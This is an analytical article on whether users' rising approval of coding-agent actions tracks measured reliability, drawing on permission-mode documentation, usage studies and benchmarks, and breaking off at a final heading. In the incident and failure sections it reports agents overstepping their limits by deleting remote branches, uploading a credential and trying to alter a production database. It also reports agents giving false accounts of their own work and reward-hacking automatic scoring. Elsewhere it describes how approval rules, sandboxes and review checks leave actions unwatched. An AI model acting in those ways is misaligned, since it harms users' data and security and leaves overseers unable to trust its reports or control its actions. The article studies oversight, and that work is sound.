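# Should rising user trust in coding agents track measured reliability?

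## What do coding agents ask permission for, and what does it mean to trust one?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and also acts on the user's computer by opening and changing files, running commands and contacting other machines. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples. A single command can delete data or publish a secret, so these products can show a permission prompt, which pauses the agent before a risky action until the user approves or rejects it. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and they tend to approve more automatically as they gain experience. Agents may have earned this trust, or users may have stopped checking what they approve. Telling which is true requires being clear about what the prompts cover and what a user who approves one is trusting.

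### An ordinary session

Suppose a user starts Claude Code in a project folder and asks it to fix a login form that rejects valid passwords. The session is in Manual mode, in which, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. (A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program.)

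The agent begins by reading source files. It needs no approval to read inside the project or to run harmless commands on a built-in list, such as `ls` and `grep`, which list and search files. Next it proposes a change to one file, which brings up a prompt for approval. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* notes that the user can extend the approval to further edits until the session ends. The agent then needs to run the project's tests with `npm test` to find out whether the fix works.

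Anthropic's documentation reproduces the prompt for this command. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test` commands; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. The user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. If the user gives a reason for a no, the agent continues in another way; otherwise, its turn ends.

### What each choice leaves unreviewed

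One-time approval shows the user more than the other options do, but still less than it seems to. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration names, and the agent may have edited that script a minute earlier, so the user learns little from the command alone. Many users don't read requests closely anyway. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. These are self-reports from volunteers, so users probably read less carefully than the figures suggest.

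"Don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same repository, the folder tree that holds the project and its history. The rule matches the text of a command, regardless of what the command does. `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that display the history, whereas `Bash(git *)` allows every command of the version-control program git, including those that delete branches. Devbox launches other programs, so a rule for `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes everything in the current folder. Claude Code splits chained commands and checks each part, so approval of the first part doesn't extend to the second. But once a rule exists, nobody reviews the commands that match it, no matter how much the project changes.

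A user can also auto-approve actions, letting them run without a prompt. Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode auto-approves file edits inside the project folder and several file commands there, including deletion. Its `bypassPermissions` mode removes nearly every prompt, though an attempt to erase the home directory still triggers one by default. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated machines where the agent can't damage anything that matters.

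A sandbox instead relies on the operating system to limit what commands can touch, and nobody judges each command individually. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which determines what Codex can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. Under the settings OpenAI recommends for a version-controlled folder, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the workspace without asking, with the network off, and it asks before going outside the workspace or online. A test command that stays within those limits would run without a prompt. Actions inside the sandbox go unreviewed, and the sandbox may restrict less than the user imagines. For example, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's other tools, and a sandboxed command can still delete the working folder.

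Finally, the user can leave the decision to an automatic approval check, a model that reviews actions and allows or blocks them. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Codex offers a similar reviewer for actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. In auto mode, most file reads and edits inside the project skip the check, and a harmful action will run if the check wrongly allows it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for several subscription plans in August, and newer versions start terminal sessions in auto mode on nearly every plan. Someone who wants to see the `npm test` prompt now usually has to choose Manual mode.

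### Reviewing an action and reviewing the code

All these settings apply to actions before they run. Reviewing the finished code is a separate job, in which the reviewer reads a diff, the list of lines the agent added and removed, and looks for bugs, security holes and changes nobody asked for. Version control keeps earlier states of the project, so a bad edit is usually easy to undo, which is partly why Anthropic lets edits inside the project through without a check.

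A command can cause damage that doesn't appear in the diff. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes an agent that deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token (a credential that works like a password) to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted to restructure a live production database. Each of these could happen without any change to the project's source code, so a reviewer could read the whole diff carefully and find no sign of it.

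The deletion leaves its trace elsewhere, in a missing branch or a log of commands. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how, after an alert, the company's security staff use such logs to work out what happened. The logs contain the original request, the agent's tool activity and the approval decisions. They help with diagnosis, but only after the deletion, and Codex doesn't export them to a monitoring system unless someone turns that feature on.

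Reviewing an agent's actions can also miss faults in its code. When a user lets the agent run the tests, the permission request doesn't show whether the login fix lets in people with the wrong password. Action review and code review overlap only where code does harm when it runs, as with a build script that sends a secret to an outside server. A user could catch that by reading the diff before the script runs.

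In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents said they manually review the agent's changes, and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. Both habits are good for code quality, but they don't replace looking at commands before they run, because a later review can't reverse a command that can't be undone.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Research on automation has long distinguished trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as pressing "yes" without reading. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill. One of Salerno's interviewees, for example, often approves requests without much thought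 because of a rush to deliver, which is reliance that need not involve much trust.

People who are inclined to trust automation can also watch it closely. Lee and See recount an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

Reliability, by contrast, is a property of the agent: how often and how consistently it does what the user asked without causing harm. It is only meaningful for a specified kind of task, since an agent might be very reliable at writing tests and unreliable at moving a database.

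Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the automation's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They link overtrust to misuse, or overreliance on automation, and distrust to disuse, or neglect of it, two terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite error and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. With a coding agent, misuse might be auto-approving database commands because the agent writes good tests, and disuse might be manually inspecting the same harmless test run for a year.

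Trust that is calibrated on average can still be too high for some tasks and too low for others. Lee and See therefore add functional specificity, the degree to which trust differs between the separate functions of a system, and temporal specificity, the degree to which it follows changes in capability over time. A single feeling about "Claude Code" has neither, because it applies equally to test runs and production deployments and stays the same when the vendor swaps in a new model. Usage logs record reliance rather than attitudes, so the practical test of calibrated trust is whether reliance rises and falls with reliability on the task at hand.

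### What the user might be trusting

A user who approves a command may be trusting that the agent will do the task well, that none of its actions will do harm, or that some check will catch any harmful action it attempts. The check may be a second model, a sandbox or the user's own reading.

Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the others. Passing tests and tidy diffs are signs of good work, but they are much weaker evidence about harm, because the incidents in Anthropic's log came from overeager agents, which took initiative the user had not intended while trying to help. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others. Trust in a check can also raise approval without any change in the agent. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or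 isolated environment, which is sensible if the isolation holds.

Whether a person or a model does the checking, the catch rate is the share of harmful actions the check blocks, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. A false alarm is a harmless action that it blocks. The base rate is the share of all actions submitted for approval that are harmful, and it strongly affects how accurate a check seems in use. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a made-up but plausible base rate, a check that catches 80% of harmful actions and blocks 1% of harmless ones will stop 8 harmful actions, let 2 through and raise about 100 false alarms. More than nine in ten of its blocks will be mistakes, even though both percentages look good.

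The same arithmetic limits what an approval rate can show about how carefully users review requests. Of those 10,000 requests, a reviewer who rejected every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.9%, while one who never looked would approve 100%. Users also reject harmless actions they don't want, and variation in how often they do this could easily exceed that difference of 0.1 percentage points.

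Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored the base rate when balancing false alarms against missed events. Permission prompts resemble these alarms. In Manual mode, they depend mostly on the type of action and not on evidence of danger, so nearly all of them interrupt the user for something harmless. People will probably switch them off or click through them.

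### Why approval might rise

Approval could rise because agents have improved and fewer of their requests should be refused. Users may also have become better at wording tasks precisely, setting up a sandbox first and recognizing which commands need closer checking. They may also have watched hundreds of actions do no harm and concluded that the next one probably won't either. How far such a record supports that conclusion depends on how rare the harm is.

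Users can approve requests for convenience without believing the agent is reliable. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Users can also become habituated, meaning they respond less to a prompt because they have seen it repeatedly, not because they have new evidence. Either could raise approval rates even while the agent was getting worse.

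These causes are hard for an observer to tell apart, and perhaps for the user too. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely after it has performed reliably. Another interviewee worried about permissions at first, noticed that the requests were all similar, and "stopped caring". That could be a reasonable inference from experience or habituation, and the click would look the same in a log either way.

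## How does approval change as users gain experience?

Logs can show how beginners differ from people with hundreds of sessions behind them, though not why a user approved an action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, is the largest study of this kind. It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. Others come from its API, which customers use to build their own agents, and there the researchers could see only individual actions. The researchers couldn't read the interactions themselves because of privacy constraints, so a Claude model classified them, for example by how complex a task was or why a user had stepped in.

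### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approve about 20% of the time. This share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Interruptions rose along with auto-approval, which suggests that people who auto-approve may still be paying attention. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working on a message until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

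The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose smoothly across model releases from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced jumps, and that users were probably also building trust and setting more ambitious tasks. The smooth rise is fairly weak evidence of trust, because people take up a new model over days or weeks and the published curve is a seven-day average, so better models could also produce a smooth rise. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the user base was doubling.

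Anthropic explains the two trends in Claude Code as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and the company advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action. It also thinks models could handle more autonomy than users give them, partly because its own staff intervened less while their success rate on hard tasks rose.

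In the API data, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The difference fits this account, in which experienced users delegate the complex work, but it fits a less comfortable explanation equally well. Anthropic also suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are very many steps, in which case people may check a smaller share of them simply because there are more.

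### Who gets to 750 sessions?

The auto-approve figures compare accounts at different stages, and those with the most sessions belong to unusually heavy users. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so even someone who joined on the first eligible day would have needed about five sessions a day, weekends included, to reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out.

Selection alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve everything and the other 800 never do. If 8% of the first group and 3% of the second reach 750 sessions, 16 auto-approvers and 24 others remain. The auto-approve rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, though no user has come to trust the agent more. These numbers are invented, but it's plausible that auto-approvers would run more sessions, since they don't have to approve each action.

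Individual users also seem to change. Some survey respondents told Salerno and colleagues that they had grown less careful, and two of the interviewees said they grant more as they get to know a particular agent or model. The rise probably reflects both selection and changes in individual users, and only tracking the same users over time could separate the two.

Users' experience also overlaps with calendar time. Everyone in the sample started after the same date, so users could reach high session counts only late in the study, while beginners appear throughout. The late months had newer models and different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Some of the apparent effect of experience could therefore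 be a response to a better product, which would be a good reason to approve more.

Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so every new user started at the cautious end and could only move toward more auto-approval. Some may have wanted auto-approve from the start but taken a while to find it. The gradual rise doesn't rule this out, because overall use would also rise gradually if users each turned it on once, at different times.

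### What the interruptions are for

The rise in interruptions is the main evidence that experienced users are still watching the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that the rise may partly reflect harder tasks, which need more human input. In its data, people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex.

Counting interruptions by turn also inflates the rise if experienced users' turns contain more actions. In the later study of expertise, a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. Expertise there means command of the task at hand, not time with the product. But if turns lengthen with experience in roughly that proportion, a 5% interruption rate for new users is one interruption per 100 actions, and a 9% rate for experienced users is one per 133. Experienced users would then interrupt more of their turns but step in less often per action.

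Even a real rise in watching wouldn't show that users catch harmful actions. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and did the same for 500,000 completed turns to see why the agent itself stops. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Why users interrupted it |
|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches (35%) | To correct Claude or give it technical context it lacked (32%) |
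| To collect test results or other diagnostics (21%) | Claude was too slow, had hung or was doing too much (17%) |
| To ask what an unclear or incomplete request meant (13%) | They had enough help to go on alone (7%) |
| To ask for credentials or access it didn't have (12%) | They wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) |
| To get approval before acting (11%) | They changed their minds about what they wanted (5%) |

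The users' listed reasons for interrupting don't include stopping a dangerous action. Some such cases may be counted as corrections, and the list leaves about a third of interruptions unexplained. Dangerous actions are also rare (only 0.8% of actions on the API appeared to be irreversible), so they would make up a small share of interruptions even if users caught every one. The table therefore can't show that users miss harmful actions, but it doesn't support the claim that they catch them either.

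Research on other groups of users has found similar results. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to what an agent had done, across 20,574 sessions with Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and other agents. In 38% of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit constraint, and in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted. About nine in ten episodes made extra work for the developer and reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. The count omits problems that developers didn't notice or didn't complain about in the chat.

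Tang and colleagues also found that in 23% of episodes the agent gave a false account of its own work, such as whether it had succeeded. This is a problem for users who have moved from approving to monitoring, because they depend more on the agent's summary when they aren't reading the commands. Objections became less frequent during the study, but a growing share of them concerned false reports and broken constraints.

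Users also cannot always interrupt an agent in time. Interruption works well when the agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but an auto-approved command to delete a folder may finish before the user has read it.

### Stops that the agent makes itself

If users check an agent's work less often, it helps if the agent stops to ask questions. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. The company takes this as a sign that the model can recognize its own uncertainty to some degree, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Most of the stops in the table concern what the user wants or what the agent lacks, and only 11% were requests for approval before acting.

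*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found, contrary to Anthropic's claim, that users interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked for clarification (about 3%). The Stanford dataset holds almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, that open-source developers chose to make public. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since *SWE-chat* appears to count uses of a dedicated question tool, while Anthropic's count of stops includes pauses to collect test results. The users also differ, as those in *SWE-chat* are early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes it. Even with these caveats, the public sessions don't support Anthropic's claim.

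Users seem to stay involved even when they leave the coding to the agent. They pushed back on the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code. Such sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months, yet the interruption rate stayed stable. However, most of this pushback comes after a turn has ended, when any harmful command has already run.

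### Prompts, plans and standing rules

Users who still see permission prompts approve almost all of them. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% by August. The company doesn't describe the sample behind either figure, so the difference may not be a trend. A real increase would be a little surprising, because saved rules remove routine commands from the queue. The remaining commands should be more unusual, and a careful reader would reject more of them. Better agents could still raise the approval rate by proposing fewer bad commands.

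The same users appear to pay closer attention when Claude Code is about to move from planning to acting. According to Anthropic's August announcement, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In the SWE-chat logs, the step at which Claude Code leaves planning and starts to act makes up 0.1% of all its tool calls but is the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns.

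Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively. In February it had interpreted rising auto-approval as a change in how users supervise, and in August it was introducing a replacement for the prompts, so it had a reason to stress how badly they work. Its explanation may well be right, but the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't establish it. Users may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, whereas a request to run the tests is nearly always fine, so even attentive users would reject far more plans than commands.

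Approval rates also leave out every command that no longer triggers a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either almost half of users or about a quarter let the agent run almost any command without asking. 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

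An outside count from earlier in the year found broad rules less often. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public repositories. Of these, 14.5% let the agent run any Python program, 22.2% let it delete files with `rm`, and 19.7% let it publish changes with `git push`, all without asking. Only 1.1% forbade anything. The share of users with at least one broad rule should be higher than the share of files, because each file belongs to one project and a user may have many. UpGuard points out that Claude Code itself offers to save rules after repeated approvals, and that these rules can be broad; a developer who accepts one may be agreeing to more than they would have written themselves.

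The rate of full auto-approve understates how much users have delegated, because a session in which the agent can run any Python program without asking still counts as manual.

### Beyond Claude Code

No comparable figures by experience exist for other agents, but their makers describe the same habits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex users tired of prompts switch to full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python`. The paper's example of 10,000 actions shows the pressure on users, since 720 would have stopped to wait for a person. At Cursor, Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Cursor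 now starts new users with an automatic approval check, as Claude Code does on most plans. Beginners no longer start by approving everything by hand, so nobody can repeat the February comparison on them.

The best test of the monitoring theory across products is a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026). Respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and most used several at once. If experienced users replace approval with other kinds of supervision, developers who give agents more autonomy should supervise them more in other ways. Instead, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. While 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, only 20%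 log or audit its actions. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

Autonomy also depended little on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security work explained 2.1%. Much of the remaining variation could come from individual developers treating their own tasks differently, so the result doesn't prove that people trust agents indiscriminately. But if reliance followed reliability, and agents were clearly better at some activities than others, the type of activity should explain more than 2.1% of the variation.

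Developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to skip close review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it doesn't exist only because heavy users hear about more incidents.

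## How reliable are coding agents, and is reliability rising?

Giving an agent more freedom makes sense if it has become reliable enough. The usual evidence is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that the agent completes, and these scores have risen fast. But a user who no longer reads the agent's commands also needs to know how it fails, which a score of 90% doesn't show. The agent may fail at the same tasks every time, or at any task one time in ten. It may not notice that it has failed, and a failure could be anything from an unfinished function to a deleted database.

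Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from those conditions. The evidence goes out of date when the model or its tools change. A user whose vendor replaces the model is therefore relying partly on experience with a different product.

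### What one success rate leaves out

Two agents can both complete 90% of tasks but differ in consistency. An erratic agent might have a 90% chance of success each time it attempts any task, while a steady one always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. If each agent does the same job on eight nights, such as updating a project's external libraries, the erratic agent has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding every night. The steady agent has a 90% chance, because it either succeeds at a given job every time or fails every time.

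Each agent has about a 43% chance of completing all of eight different jobs picked at random. The steady agent is still easier to work with, because its user can find out which jobs it fails at and do those by hand. The erratic agent's user can't tell from its failures which jobs to do by hand.

Similar arithmetic applies within one long job. An agent that needs to get eight steps right, with a 90% chance at each, succeeds 43% of the time if it never repairs a mistake. This shows how quickly a small failure rate compounds, but it isn't a forecast, because real agents often repair mistakes and their failures aren't independent (a misread instruction can spoil every later step).

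### Measuring the four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures these with twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1.

Consistency concerns whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For outcomes, the researchers run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, p̂. With T tasks, the score is:

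C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task that it always completes or always fails, and 0 on a task that it completes half the time. The steady agent above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64, although their success rates are identical. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, which slightly raises the scores of erratic agents. An agent that succeeded by coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five tosses can't split evenly and are sometimes lopsided by chance. Other consistency metrics measure how much the agent's choice of actions, their order, and its costs vary between runs.

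Robustness is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. The changes are reworded instructions, new data formats, and tool failures such as timeouts. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when the user rewords the request scores 0.75.

Predictability depends on the agent's stated confidence. To measure calibration, the researchers sort tasks into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence, c̄, with the share of tasks that succeeded, ȳ. They then weight each gap by the number of tasks in the bin, n, out of N in total:

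calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |ȳ − c̄|

If an agent is 80% confident on each of 50 tasks and completes 40 of them, those tasks add nothing to the error. If it completes only 20, the gap between its confidence and its success rate is 0.4. The calibration score is 1 minus the total error.

An agent can be well calibrated without showing which of its results are likely to be wrong. If it reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds at 90% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the user decide which results to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

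The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same 0.99 as an agent with high-severity violations in 1%, though someone whose database is at stake would not consider them equal. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters.

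### Reliability across model generations

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability hardly improved on GAIA, which has 165 general tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. It improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench tasks whose answer keys had passed an earlier check.

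| Dimension | Change across model generations |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes still varied between runs, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Most models coped well with faults and new formats; rewording still hurt many, with modest gains in the newest |
| Predictability | Calibration improved noticeably; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse |
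| Safety | The newest models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

The small overall gain understates some progress, because two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum for most models and the overall score leaves out the improvement in safety. The lack of progress on consistency is harder to discount. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

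Neither benchmark tests work on a software project. The τ-bench results rest on very few tasks, and a language model judged the violations. Each benchmark also used a single scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), and a coding product with a better one might be more consistent. The results therefore give users of coding agents a reason to doubt that reliability rises automatically with capability, but they are weak evidence about how reliable any particular product is.

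Rabanser and colleagues also note that coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because a person reviewed their output before it took effect. If that person stops reviewing, the agent has to be reliable enough to work without that check.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of progress on software tasks is the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long human experts need for each task, usually by paying them to attempt it. For each agent, it then fits a curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts five hours, not to how long the agent runs.

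These horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

Horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter. In February 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, a difference of a factor of about 14. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, which is why Cotra's figure is lower, but the ratio is still instructive.

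Even 80% is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If the February curve held at higher success rates, 99% success would be limited to tasks that take a person about nine seconds or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The nine-second estimate is also doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A smooth curve through that range can be badly wrong about short tasks, which make up much of coding agents' work.

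By late 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's older task suite. METR warned in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that the suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where success depends on judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

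Other recent tests show a similar split. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

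The upward trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

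### From benchmarks to the next action

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who has watched an agent do similar work several times may therefore know more about its chances than they could learn from the published horizon.

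METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear goals that a program can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Measured performance falls substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring, so users can expect some code that passes its tests to be unfit for use.

Agents can also cheat on automatic scoring. In a reward hack, the agent gets a good score without doing the job properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A developer who only glances at passing tests has not checked for this. METR searches for reward hacks with language models and keywords, has several people review the suspicious runs, and rescores them where necessary.

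Task-completion scores also leave out harm done along the way. The rule-violation rates on τ-bench are closer to measuring what a permission prompt is meant to prevent, and their fall is encouraging. But τ-bench's rules cover things like identity checks and refunds, so the rates are weak evidence of whether an agent will delete a git branch.

Incident reports usually can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Pan and colleagues point out that public accounts of AI failures rarely include the number of tasks or tool calls during which failures could have happened. Ten reported deletions would be alarming in a thousand sessions but reassuring in a billion. An increase in reports from one year to the next may only mean that more people are using agents.

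### Do experienced users get better results?

Benchmarks leave out the user, who words the task and corrects the agent along the way. Reliability in practice depends on both the user and the agent, and some evidence suggests it has risen.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If people had intervened less only because they stopped paying attention, success on hard tasks would probably not have doubled. But the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, and someone deciding whether to check the work needs to know the failure rate. Anthropic's staff also know the product unusually well and probably got better at using it during those months, which may explain some of the improvement.

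The same could be true of other experienced users. A developer who has learned to specify a job precisely should see the agent succeed more often, and would be right to trust it with more freedom than a beginner does, partly because of the developer's own skill.

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found a clear link between success and user expertise. A model rated the user's expertise in each session and judged whether they achieved their goal. "Verified" success also required evidence such as passing tests or committed code. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

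| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Failed with no code written, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15% of the time for experts and 4% of the time for novices.

The study rated how well users understood the task, so these results don't show that practice with the tool helps. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without ever having used Python. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, who averaged fewer than two sessions each, so the study could not follow individuals as they learned.

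Most of the gain also came between the novice and intermediate levels. A professional who uses Claude Code in a familiar field probably has this advantage from the first session. This expertise can explain why a professional trusts the agent more than a novice does, but it explains much less of why the same professional would auto-approve more at session 750 than at session 50. Learning to direct an agent might explain that increase, but the study didn't measure such learning.

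The ratings may also exaggerate the link between expertise and success. A model judged both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify. Users who ask for tests tend to get the passing tests that count as verified success. A session that goes badly can also make its user look less expert. The first problem matters less for the gap in partial success, because partial success doesn't require hard evidence, but the second could affect both measures.

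Success rates rose over the seven-month study for people both in and outside software jobs. This is fairly good evidence that Claude Code became more useful in ordinary work, although the mix of tasks also changed. None of these figures measures harmful actions, so they are much better evidence that the agent is competent than that the commands it runs are safe.

### Can an agent tell when it has failed?

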